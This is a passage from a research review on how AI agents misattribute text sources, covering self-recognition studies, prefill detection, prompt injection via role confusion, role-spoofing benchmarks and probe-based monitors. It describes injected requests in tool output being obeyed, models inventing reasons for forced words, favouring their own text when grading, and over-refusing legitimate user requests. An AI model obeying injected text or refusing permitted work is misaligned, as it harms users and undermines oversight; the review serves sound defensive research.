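Brown and Murphy also required everyone to recall as many examples as they had originally given. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, point out that this encourages guesses, and perhaps answers that people know are not theirs. In most of their own experiments, people worked in pairs and could leave answers blank. People still claimed some of their partner's ideas, but they more often attributed their own ideas to their partner. Earlier recall studies had mostly missed this second error because they only asked people to recall their own ideas.

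Working in pairs also removed a bias toward crediting other people. In a group of four, three-quarters of the ideas come from others, so "somebody else" is the best guess when memory fails. But an agent deep into a long session may well have written most of the text in its context, so guessing the most likely source would lead it to claim outside text as its own.

People are especially likely to claim someone else's idea as their own if they have improved it. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, had students improve some of their group's ideas, imagine others and leave the rest alone. A week later, the students tried to recall only their own ideas. In the second of two studies, they wrongly claimed an average of 1.6 ideas they had improved, 0.7 they had imagined and 0.6 they had left alone, from sets of equal size. Improving the ideas for an older person instead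 of themselves made no difference, so personal relevance was not the cause. Perfect and Stark think improving an idea leaves the same kind of mental traces as inventing one.

Similarly, in the chatbot study by Zindulka and colleagues, people who put a chatbot's idea into their own words usually claimed the idea as their own. Agents often rewrite outside text, so a test for other-to-self errors should include a condition in which the agent edits a passage before being asked where it came from.

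### Can a model recognise its own writing?

A model has no memory of text it wrote in another conversation. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities, describes its recognition task as relying on regularities in the text instead of recall. The model has to judge whether a passage is the kind of thing it would write.

Studies disagree about how well models recognize their own text. According to the review of earlier work in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026), Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 could reliably tell its own text from human text, whether it saw one passage at a time or two side by side.

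Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, write 100 texts each of about 100 words, then showed every model all 1,000. They did the same with texts of about 500 words. When asked only whether they had written a text, the models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones. A model that always answered "no" would have scored 90%, because nine texts in ten came from other models.

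A model with accuracy below 90% may still be able to recognise its own text. Suppose a model claims 80% of its own texts and rejects 80% of everyone else's. It separates the two well, with a $d'$ of 1.68, but its accuracy is 80%, lower than the 90% it would get by rejecting every text. The paper also reports F1, a more informative measure that combines the share of its own texts that a model claims with the share of its claims that are right. The model in this example would get an F1 of 44%, and one that claimed every text would get 18%. All ten real models scored below 30%, so any ability they had was weak.

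In a second task, the models had to pick the author from a list of all ten. They were right between 10% and 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Most of that score concerns other models' texts, so it measures self-recognition less than the general ability to tell models apart. For the longer texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these had written only 40% of the texts. Six of the ten models never named themselves.

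Some of the reasons had nothing to do with the text. In one case GPT-5 leaned towards "no" because claiming authorship without certainty seemed unwise, and in another it ruled itself out on the assumption that GPT-5 had not been released. So a model can have information about its own style and still give the wrong answer.

### Why the studies disagree

St. Amand and colleagues tested up to 21 models on answers to the same prompts. They showed a model one or two answers at a time, either inside the user's message or as the model's own earlier turns. In the single-answer tests, they gave equal weight to the model's own text and to other models' text, so a model that always said "no" scored 50%.

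Researchers found that models often claim whatever answer they consider good as their own. The models identified their own answers almost perfectly when the other answer came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. When asked which of two answers was better, rather than which they had written, the models made largely the same choices. A strong model tested against weak ones can therefore seem to recognize its own writing when it is only picking the better answer.

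Quality doesn't fully explain the results. St. Amand and colleagues used public ratings of the models to estimate how each would do against text from an equally strong model. The table counts the models above chance. It includes some models twice because they ran both with and without reasoning.

| Where the text appears | What the model sees | Above chance against an equal |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | Two answers | 21 of 23 |
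| User's message | One answer | 19 of 23 |
| Model's earlier turns | Two answers | 12 of 12 |
| Model's earlier turns | One answer | 8 of 12, all twelve within 5 points of chance |

The last row is the closest to an agent's situation. An agent rereading its session sees only one version of each message, already under its own role tag. In that format, models could hardly use style to tell their own text from a similarly capable writer's.

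These differences explain much of the conflict. Panickssery and colleagues compared GPT-4's text with human text, which usually differs from GPT-4's more than another assistant's text does. Bai and colleagues used ten assistants and showed one text at a time. A high score in the first setting is weak evidence that an agent can notice a paragraph from another agent.

Another problem with asking a model directly is that an answer such as "I wouldn't write that" may describe assistants in general rather than the model itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, didn't study authorship, but they asked models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves were no better than their predictions about "capable AI agents in general".

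### Words the model did not choose

A more direct test is to put words into the model's reply. Many programming interfaces let a developer supply the start of the reply, called a prefill, which the model then continues. The prefill carries the assistant's role tag, so a model that accepts it as its own is reading the tag correctly, but the tag is wrong because the developer supplied the text. The same situation can arise in ordinary use, for example when a user switches models halfway through a session and the new model inherits the old one's replies.

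In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually answered that it was an accident.

A model could get this right just by noticing from the conversation that "bread" doesn't fit. To test whether it also used its internal state, Lindsey recorded the activation pattern that occurs when the model is about to talk about bread. He then reran the conversation and added this pattern while the model was processing the original sentence, before the forced word. The text was identical, but Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for it.

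Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and added the pattern for an unrelated word as a control for the disturbance itself. Adding the right pattern later, when the model was asked whether the word was an accident, did not have the same effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared, much as people recognise an idea by remembering how they came to it.

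Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly. Lindsey calls such abilities highly unreliable. A random word is also about the easiest intrusion to spot. The travel agency's "I have compared all the fares" would probably be harder, because an agent in the middle of a fare search might say the same thing.

### Lower uncertainty on its own text

A model may also react to its own text without anyone asking about it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a reaction in the model's uncertainty about the next token. They measured it as entropy:

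$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 when it splits probability evenly between two tokens. For Llama 3.1 70B, the median entropy was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages, about the entropy of an even choice among six tokens.

Chat replies and web pages differ in many ways, so the researchers had five models answer the same 20 prompts and then measured each model's entropy on its own answers and on the others'. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. If one model's writing had been more predictable in general, all five would have had the lowest entropy on that model's answers.

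The effect grew with model size, from essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 at about 70 billion. It also depended on post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The untuned version of Llama showed no such gap.

OLMo 3, whose developers have released versions from several stages of training, shows when the gap appears. It was absent at first. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, the gap appeared only for text in the assistant's turn, so the model reacted to its own text only if the role tag also marked it as the assistant's. After training on preferences between answers, the gap appeared wherever the text was placed, and reinforcement learning then widened it.

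G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to surprise. The surprise $S$ of a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model had given it. They added single tokens of varying surprise to a fixed text and found that entropy changed roughly as follows:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

On average, a token the model itself produces has a surprise $S$ equal to the entropy $H$ before it, so $S-H$ measures how much more or less surprising a token was than expected. The slope $a$ was similar in all conditions. The constant $\beta$ was strongly negative only in chat format, so in a chat the model became more certain even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. When the researchers shifted the model's internal representation of surprise upwards, entropy also rose.

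This is a limited form of recognition, because it doesn't require the model to represent who wrote the text. A model's own text is mostly predictable to it, and a run of predictable tokens makes it more certain of what comes next. Text from another source would presumably have much the same effect if it were as predictable.

### Comparing the reply with an intention

The same paper also tested explicit detection, in which the model has to report that somebody else began its answer. The researchers used pairs of prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". After the first prompt, Llama tended to settle on one of the same few foods before writing its first word. A prefill of "Haggis is" contradicted that choice, and the model's entropy was higher than when the same words followed the request to describe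 haggis.

Next, the researchers told the model to answer and then say whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. It reliably detected short prefills in five of eight subject areas, putting the probability of a prefill between 0.56 and 0.99.

To find out what the model was comparing, the researchers changed its stored intention. A model stores intermediate results for each token it reads and uses them to process later tokens. When the prefilled answer was about haggis, they replaced the results stored for the open question with those from the request to describe haggis. The intention now matched the answer, and the probability that the model reported a prefill fell below 0.01 in four subject areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

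The researchers also ran the reverse experiment. They let the model answer the open question without a prefill, then swapped in the stored results from the haggis prompt. In all eight areas, this could make the model report a prefill that had never happened. Both experiments suggest that the model checks whether its answer agrees with an intention stored with the user's question.

This intention doesn't record whether the model wrote anything, because the stored results depend only on the text up to that point and a fresh call with the same conversation will produce them again. The comparison therefore tests whether an answer is what the model would have said. An inserted answer passes if it matches the model's plan, and the model may deny writing an answer it did write if random sampling produced an unusual one.

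Explicit detection doesn't seem to use the surprise signal. The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just as the model began its verdict. When they split the swap into two parts, the part involving the model's representations of surprise and entropy left the verdict unchanged, and the rest reproduced the whole effect.

Measuring entropy therefore does not test whether a model can report an intrusion. A model might become more uncertain in response to outside text but still claim to have written it when asked. It might also fail to answer a question about authorship even though its next words depend on whether it wrote the text. G. and Lindsey suggest that this may explain why, in earlier work, a text's predictability seemed to account for models' preference for their own writing but not for their explicit claims of authorship.

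The experiment on stored intentions used very simple prompts and only one model, Llama 3.1 70B, which is well behind current models. Nobody knows how either mechanism behaves in an agent's context, where the model's own text alternates with tool output and documents every few hundred words.

### Recognition across personas

Operators often give an agent a persona, such as a cheerful shop assistant or a terse engineer. G. (2026) tested how this affects a model's recognition of its own text in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*. Llama 3.1 70B wrote one-sentence news summaries under 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. It then judged whether it had written each summary, both under each persona and as the plain assistant.

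As the plain assistant, the model gave a probability of about 0.85–0.88 that it had written its own ordinary summaries, and close to zero that it had written human ones. It gave about the same probability for summaries that its untuned base version had actually written as for its own. For text it had written under other personas, the probability ranged from 0.89 for the librarian to 0.05 for the pirate.

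The results were lopsided between pairs of unusual characters. As a pirate, the model gave a probability of 0.97 to having written the dragon's summaries, but as a dragon it gave only 0.30 to the pirate's. Similarity between the two voices can't explain this, because similarity works both ways. For the most distinctive personas, the best predictor was how much lower the model's entropy on the text was under that persona than as the plain assistant:

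$$\Delta H_A = H_{\text{assistant}}(\text{text}) - H_{\text{persona}}(\text{text})$$

A persona tended to claim text as its own when the text suited that persona better than it suited the default assistant. G. tried 22 other personas as the baseline instead of the assistant, and none worked as well across the distinctive characters. The proposed explanation is that the model compares two hypotheses, that its current persona wrote the text or that the default assistant did.

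This evidence is correlational and comes from one model, and the resulting rule predicted the claims of held-out personas only moderately well ($r = 0.47$). If the rule holds more widely, an operator who gives an agent a strong house style also changes which outside text the agent is likely to accept as its own. Testing the same model without its persona could then give misleading results.

### How often stronger models notice

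Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more capable models. They asked harmless questions, such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept only those that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other answer into the model's reasoning, the start of its reply, or an earlier turn of the conversation. For models whose reasoning outsiders can't edit, they put an imitation block of reasoning at the start of the visible reply.

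Claude Opus 4.5 never disowned text that the researchers had not altered. When asked about text they had inserted, it identified the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was. With the strongest prompting they tried, it identified 95% of the inserted reasoning. The model was therefore able to recognize inserted text, but often didn't when asked an ordinary question.

The model often departed from the inserted text without identifying it as inserted. With inserted reasoning, it returned to its own preference in 48.6% of trials, and in about half of those it still said the reasoning was its own. In another 11% of all trials, it identified the reasoning as foreign and followed it anyway. In the remaining 40% or so, it followed the reasoning without noticing the insertion. Across the models, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.08$).

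Detection and resistance also responded to different cues. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Claude models detected it much more often but were not consistently more likely to resist it. Resistance depended most on the direction of the argument, and models were far more likely to abandon a text that contradicted their preference than one that supported it. A test that inserts only contradicting text will therefore overstate a model's resistance to text that supports its preference.

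In longer transcripts of software work, irrelevant clues affected the models' answers. Some models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded than if it had failed. Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the test software had left in messages from GPT-5.2, and removing the tags changed the results. Claude Opus 4.6 denied having produced nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

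To remove such clues, Wang and colleagues took fixed conversations and replaced single turns. Opus 4.6 did best of the 14 models tested. About 80% of the time, it rated a replaced turn as more likely to have been tampered with than an original one, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the researchers just asked for a continuation, the models almost never mentioned that anything was wrong, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. This second result is the better guide to how an agent will behave at work, because agents are rarely asked who wrote their last message.

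### What happens when the agent accepts the text

An agent that accepts outside text as its own often skips the check it would otherwise make, as with the fares to Lisbon. When it does check, it may be too easy on the text. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models tend to judge work more leniently when it appears as their own.

Accepting text as its own can also distort an agent's choices between alternatives. Developers often use one model to grade answers from several, and the grader tends to favour its own, which is known as self-preference. St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to recognise their own text and then had them rank answers to everyday instructions. Two moved their own answers up, while the smallest mostly moved them down.

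In the more telling experiment, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B to make the source error by claiming text from Qwen 3.0 30B as its own. When grading, it then ranked Qwen's answers an average of 1.14 places higher. A second model, trained to claim a larger GPT-OSS model's text, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. At least in these two cases, the preference therefore followed claimed authorship rather than real authorship. An agent that confuses a supplier's proposal with its own draft might favour it in the same way when comparing offers, but nobody has tested this.

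An agent's explanations also become less useful when it mistakes outside text for its own. In Lindsey's experiment, the model that accepted a forced word explained why the word had occurred to it. An agent that has accepted someone else's conclusion could give a fluent account of how it reached that conclusion, and an investigator who asked only the agent would have no reason to look for an outside source. This is one reason an attacker might want to imitate an agent's reasoning.

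Making agents more suspicious is only a partial remedy. When Wang and colleagues warned models that someone might have inserted text, the models detected more insertions but also disowned more of their own unaltered text. An agent that disowns its own work may repeat a payment or undo a correct change.

The harness receives every token the model produces, so it can keep a separate record of them and mark any other text in the assistant's turn as inserted. This would identify a prefill or a reply from another model, even if the text matched what the agent's own model would have said. It would not help with the travel agency's email, which arrived under the correct tag. In that case, the agent needs to check the log for its own fare search before relying on the result.

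## Text credited to the wrong role

In the Lisbon example, a hotel asked the reader of its email to add an airport transfer, and the agent booked one and listed it among the user's requests. Although the email was correctly tagged as tool output, the agent credited the hotel's sentence to the user and so gave it the user's authority. Text that imitates a trusted role can gain that role's authority in the same way, so prompt injection researchers have studied role errors more closely than any other kind of source error.

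### The order of authority

The instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, ranks the authority of text by its role, with system messages first, user messages second and tool output last. Earlier models had learned to follow instructions but not to choose between conflicting ones. OpenAI later added the developer role between system and user.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, write the rule as a procedure. It starts with $B_0$, the set of all possible replies, and goes through the roles from the top. If $C_i$ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of role $i$, then

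$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the operator limits replies to 50 words and the user asks for Italian, the model should follow both instructions and write up to 50 words of Italian. If the user asks for 200 words instead, no reply can satisfy both, and the model should follow the operator's limit.

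This procedure settles conflicts, but the hotel's request doesn't conflict with anything. A trip with an airport transfer still meets all of the user's instructions, so the procedure alone would let the agent book the transfer. The agent also needs a rule that tool output has no authority to give instructions. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* describes the tool role as content to use but never obey.

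*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that whether a message is an instruction or data depends on context. If the user wants a summary of a hotel's email that requests a transfer, the agent should mention the request in the summary. If the user writes "do whatever the hotel asks", the same request has the user's authority.

To train the hierarchy into GPT-5-Mini, Guo and colleagues gave it simple tasks in which a lower-ranking message contradicted a higher-ranking one. A second model wrote the contradicting messages, tried them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them. A short program checked each reply, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that followed the higher-ranking message. Across 16 benchmarks, the average share of such replies rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. A score for how much users like the model's replies fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

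Many open models follow the hierarchy poorly. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave eight of them contradictory formatting and style rules, one from the system and one from the user. The share of replies that followed the system ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 8B to 96% for the best model. The researchers also put both rules in the user's message to measure the effect of the system role. Three models followed a rule more often when it came from the system, three followed it less often, and two showed no real difference.

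In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated three things that usually change together: an instruction's position in the input, its role, and the label the text gives it. They kept the wording fixed and scored nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open models. When two contradictory instructions were in one message, models followed the first 72–95% of the time, but only 23–63% of the time when they were in separate messages. In tasks where the agent had to choose a tool or a file, every model, with and without reasoning, followed a policy at the start of the input less often when it was in the real system role than when it was user text with a label naming the operator. By a keyword count, at most 3% of the replies that followed one instruction over the other mentioned the conflict, so a user would seldom learn of it.

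### Measuring which role a model perceives

A model's replies alone don't show whether it misidentified a text's source or trusted that source too much. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell therefore examined the model's activations for signs of how it perceived the text's role.

The researchers took passages of ordinary web text and placed each one, unchanged, inside the tags for five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They trained probes to identify from the activations which tags surrounded a passage. Since the words were the same in every role, the probes could learn only how the tags changed the model's internal state. The researchers excluded the tags and controlled for position. They also required each probe to work on real, correctly tagged conversations, which were not in its training data.

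Next they applied the probes to a short conversation about growing tomatoes, in which gpt-oss-20b had written the reasoning and the replies. They tested the conversation with its correct tags, with no tags, and with a single pair of user tags around the whole of it. The table gives the average probability that the probes assigned to each text's original role.

| Original role of the text | Correct tags | No tags | All tagged as user |
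|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The probe had learned only the effect of tags, but it responded to the way the text was written. If the tags had determined the perceived role, the reasoning and the replies would have scored near zero in the last column. The result suggests that tags and style change the model's internal state in much the same way, and that style has the stronger effect.

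The same pattern appeared in 200 conversations and four open models. When the researchers put users' messages inside tool tags, the probes still assigned 76–88% to the user role and less than 20% to the tool role. With the correct tags, the user-role figures were 3 to 12 points higher.

For system text, position mattered more than style. In scrambled conversations without tags, the probe tended to score text near the start as system text, whoever had written it. When the researchers inserted a real, correctly tagged system message 100 tokens in, it scored about 5% as system text. They tested this only on gpt-oss-20b, but Laddha and colleagues also found that position was important.

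A score of 85% doesn't mean that the model is 85% sure. The probe has to divide 100% among its set of roles, with no option for "none of these", and it was trained on web pages, which look quite unlike a conversation. In a footnote, the paper also limits its claim of a shared representation to the directions that the probes measure. The model could still store the true tag elsewhere in its activations and fail to use it.

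### Does the perceived role cause the obedience?

To link the measurement to behaviour, Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 injection attempts on an agent that used gpt-oss-20b. Each time, the agent had to summarise a web page that contained the same unauthorised request, with one of 212 versions of the surrounding text. The researchers measured how strongly the request registered as user text before the agent wrote anything. The agent carried out the request in 2% of attempts in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest-scoring group.

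Some versions presented the request as the user's, and these might simply have been better attacks, so the researchers fitted a logistic regression that controlled for the role each version claimed. The coefficient for the probe's score was 6.0, so a rise of 10 points multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 ($e^{0.6}$). The score thus adds information that the claimed role doesn't provide.

Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, used one consumer graphics card to repeat a related part of the work, on text in the style of the model's reasoning. The results went in the same direction as the paper's. Mogford then asked whether what the probe measures is something the model acts on or only accompanies the real cause.

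The obvious test is to change the model's internal state without changing the text. Mogford first pushed the activations along the probe's direction, which changed the probe's score but hardly changed the model's behaviour. Pushing along a direction chosen specifically to affect compliance also did almost nothing, so the method was too weak to show anything. Mogford then replaced the model's whole representation of the passage with that of a plainly worded version. This cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size lowered it as much. With 16 prompts and one model, neither experiment settled the question.

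Two other observations are evidence against the probe's direction being the cause. About 95% of the internal difference between the two versions lay outside the directions the probes measure. Among passages in the same style, the probe's score no longer predicted success.

Charles Ye, commenting as charlescye, agreed that the probe's direction probably isn't the one the model acts on. In his view, the paper claims instead that mistaking the role causes the obedience, and the 1,000 attempts support that claim much as an instrumental variable would in economics. An economist who can't control a cause directly looks for something that shifts it and affects the outcome in no other way. Here the surrounding text shifts the perceived role. The agent's later behaviour can't have affected the earlier measurement, and Ye argues that any hidden third factor would have to be the perceived role or part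 of it.

The weak point is the condition "in no other way". The surrounding text could also make the request stand out more from the page, or make it look less like attacks from the model's training. If those effects correlated with a higher score, the result would be the same even if the perceived role were only part of the cause. Role confusion is still the most natural explanation, but the experiment doesn't separate it from these other effects.

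*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a causal test. With wording and format controlled, its probes separated commands the user had authorised from commands that were only material to process. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probes could read this distinction in layers where changing it had no effect on which tool the model chose. In later layers, swapping only the component along the role direction between two prompts changed 82–98% of the choices, while swapping everything else changed 4–7%.

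This result is not decisive, because both prompts were genuine user requests, one for the weather and one for a calculation, and so had the same role. If the direction carried only role, the swap should have had no effect. At those layers it evidently also carries information about the task, and Yu and colleagues say the test measures sensitivity to the direction and does not compare roles. In a separate experiment, an edit that pushed the model's state away from "instruction" reduced successful attacks from 46% to 26% without harming ordinary tasks. This is better evidence that the direction matters, though here too the direction may carry more than role.

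Balp-Straffon and colleagues also found that a signal that predicts a model's behavior can be a poor means of controlling it. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe predicted with 97% accuracy whether the model would follow the system or the user when the two conflicted. On a smaller set of conflicts, steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised obedience to the system only from 13% to 16%. Steering with the average of four other probes' directions raised it to 53%.

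### Newer models

The models in these experiments are small or fairly old. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested commercial models up to Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. In AgentDojo, a simulated office with email, files and a calendar, they placed a request in a tool's output in a form that imitated the user. For comparison, they had the real user make the same kind of request.

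| Model | Followed from the user | Followed from the tool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

A model that recognised the source perfectly would have a ratio near zero. For four of the six models, the sender of the request made almost no difference.

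The harness passed on the tool's output without altering any characters, which favoured the attacker. With AgentDojo's standard formatting, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Opus 5. When the researchers adapted it to another common format, the ratios were 83% and 84%. An agent's resistance can therefore depend on a formatting choice in its harness.

Edelman and colleagues also asked two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, who had sent a quoted passage. The models credited part of a tool's output to someone else only when it came from an injection that had fooled them. Probes of the models' internal states in the same conversations showed the same mistake. A match between stated source, behaviour and internal state is about the best evidence of a source error that a tester can get.

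The models' answers and the probes no longer agreed when the injected text anticipated the question. Gemma's answers almost always gave a tool as the source of the passage, and Qwen's did so in 75% of cases, while the probes still flagged every injection. A correct answer about the source doesn't prove much if the passage itself may have influenced the answer.

Another experiment compared two kinds of evidence about a text's role: content, which is what the text says and how it says it, and structure, which is the formatting that marks where messages begin and end. The researchers tested models on misleading content without misleading structure, and on random web text with misleading structure. Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely made errors on the misleading content but failed on the structure, while GPT-5.4 did worse on the content. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they are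 a poor basis for ranking models. But they show that the explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, which relies mostly on style, needs to include structure too.

### Perceiving a role or recognising an attack

An agent can resist an injection without correctly perceiving which role the text came from. It may have learned in training that requests of a certain kind are usually attacks, and refuse them whoever sends them. Ye and colleagues call this attack memorisation, and think most current resistance depends on it.

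Comparing planted requests with real user requests helps show whether a model refuses because of a request's source or its content. Opus 5 followed only 29.7% of the planted requests, the second-lowest rate in the table, so a benchmark that counted successful attacks would rank it among the safer models. But it was just as reluctant when the user made the request. Its caution in this test was a response to what the request said, and the source seems to have played no part.

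OpenAI's results allow a similar reading. After training, GPT-5-Mini's score on a fixed internal set of injections rose from 44% to 100%. A group of 127 paid testers, who could keep revising their attacks on the hierarchy, still succeeded in 11.7% of their assignments, down from 36.2% before training. The two tests used different tasks, so the gap between their results isn't a clean measure of memorisation. But the drop in the testers' success rate suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of known attacks.

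Edelman and colleagues tested how far such training carries over. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to name the right source despite misleading content and another to do so despite misleading structure, then tested both on held-out examples. The figures show how often each model named the right source.

| Test | Original | Trained on content | Trained on structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
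| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Structure like Qwen's own | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other misleading structure | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy learned almost perfectly what it was trained to do, but learned little or nothing of what the other was trained to do. A developer who tested the first copy only on new examples of misleading content would have thought the problem was solved.

It is surprising that models credit text to the wrong role, because the task has a simple solution. Messages are separated by special tokens that only the software can insert, and outside text can only resemble them. A model just needs to find the last real marker before the text and read the role after that marker. Edelman and colleagues specified the weights of a two-layer network and proved that it does this correctly for any conversation up to a set length.

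Ordinary training gives a model no reason to learn to identify roles by the real markers alone. In normal conversations, the content, the apparent structure and the real markers all point to the same role, so a model can rely on any of them without making mistakes. Researchers observed this in small networks trained on artificial conversations. The networks relied on content at first. Training against misleading content made them rely on structure instead, but they couldn't tell real markers from imitations, which had never appeared in that stage of training.

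Attack recognition also has a drawback when it works. If a model learns to discount text that sounds like its own reasoning, and can't use the tag to identify its real reasoning, it will discount that too. Ye suspects that heavy training against attacks already has this effect and makes models' written reasoning a worse guide to what they will do, though he offers this as an impression. He also says that telling a model to look out for injections can help somewhat, but it isn't clear whether the model then perceives roles better or just detects suspicious text.

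### Harmless errors and false alarms

Role errors can occur without an attacker. One user of a search assistant complained that it ran a web search and then, in later replies, repeatedly attributed the results to the user. The user, who had tried this only with Claude 3.7, also found that old results kept coming up after the conversation had moved on.

The harness may have caused this error by putting the search results inside the user's message, as Codex does with the current folder. If so, a developer could fix it by returning the results under the tool role.

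The test with misleading content used ordinary messages from several speakers, joined inside one message. It shows that models can also make harmless errors on their own. An agent gets similar input when it opens a support ticket that contains a chat log, or when a user pastes in an earlier conversation. Nobody intends to deceive the agent, but it may still mistake a customer's request from last week for something its own user wants now.

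The opposite mistake is to treat harmless text as an attack. Many systems screen tool output with a fast classifier and send anything suspicious to a slower second check. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) report in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that Anthropic runs probes on tool output in many of its products. They trained such probes on six open models and examined how the probes behave on harmless text.

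The usual test compares moments when an agent has just read an injection with other moments in the same runs. Probes do extremely well on it, but so does a simple classifier that uses only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. Kale and Vishwanath therefore built harder comparisons. Probes trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80% of cases identical to an attack but without the injection. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack, and 90% of harmless instructions meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

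Adding harmless cases of the first two kinds to the training data reduced these figures to 17%, 11% and 33%. The improved probes still caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, at a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool output. In applications not seen in training, the improved probes still raised few false alarms, but at the default threshold they caught only 58% of attacks in plain text, while the usual probes caught 95%.

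Even a 1% false alarm rate can lead to many unnecessary checks. Suppose an agent reads a million tool outputs and 100 of them contain attacks. The probe would catch about 95 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so more than 99% of the second checks would be on outputs that contain no attack.

False alarms inside the agent, like Claude Sonnet 4.6's doubts about the maintenance note in Leong's tests, can be worse because they can lead it to ignore the user. Guo and colleagues tried to prevent them by including harmless requests that looked forbidden and counting refusals as failures. Without these tasks, the model's average score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.95 to 0.83, and its helpfulness on safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61. Its average score for obeying the hierarchy rose slightly, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen the less useful model.

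### Marking roles more firmly

A role tag marks only the edges of a message, so its influence has to last through thousands of tokens of text that may sound like another role. Several proposals put the mark closer to the text. One adds a role embedding, a set of numbers that encodes the role, to each token, so that the model represents a word from a web page differently from the same word typed by the user. Another leaves gaps in the position numbers between messages, so that the model can detect where each one ends. A third gives each role its own stream of text. According to Edelman and colleagues, the papers proposing these methods report better resistance to injections, but none tested imitations of the real markers. A model also has to learn to use the new signal, and ordinary training may encourage this as little as it encourages the use of tags.

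*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that the problem can't be solved without a change in architecture. Its proof concerns models that represent trusted and untrusted text in the same way and don't enforce a separation between instructions and data. According to the paper, the origin of a text can't be recovered reliably in such a model, untrusted text reaches the computation that controls behaviour, and no finite training can cover every way to phrase an attack.

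Edelman and colleagues' two-layer network limits this argument. If outside text can't produce the real markers, the model has reliable evidence of where a text came from, and a very simple network can use it. The remaining argument is that a model can identify a text's source correctly and still be influenced by the text. That would be a failure of control, not a source error, and stronger markers alone wouldn't prevent it.

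Another option is to leave the model unchanged and monitor which role it attributes to each piece of text. The harness has a record of the role it gave each message, so if a probe finds that part of a tool's output registers as the user's words, the harness can stop the agent before it acts. Edelman and colleagues trained probes for this purpose on conversations made of random tokens, which have roles but no style. On Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, the probes caught more than 99% of the injections that could fool the model, with no false alarms in about 2,150 harmless cases. Given that sample size, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.14%.

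Those harmless cases were ordinary runs, without the look-alikes that Kale and Vishwanath used. A support ticket containing a chat log might well set off the probe, which would correctly detect that the model had confused the roles, even though there was no attack. The method also misses any injection that the model correctly credits to the tool but follows anyway.

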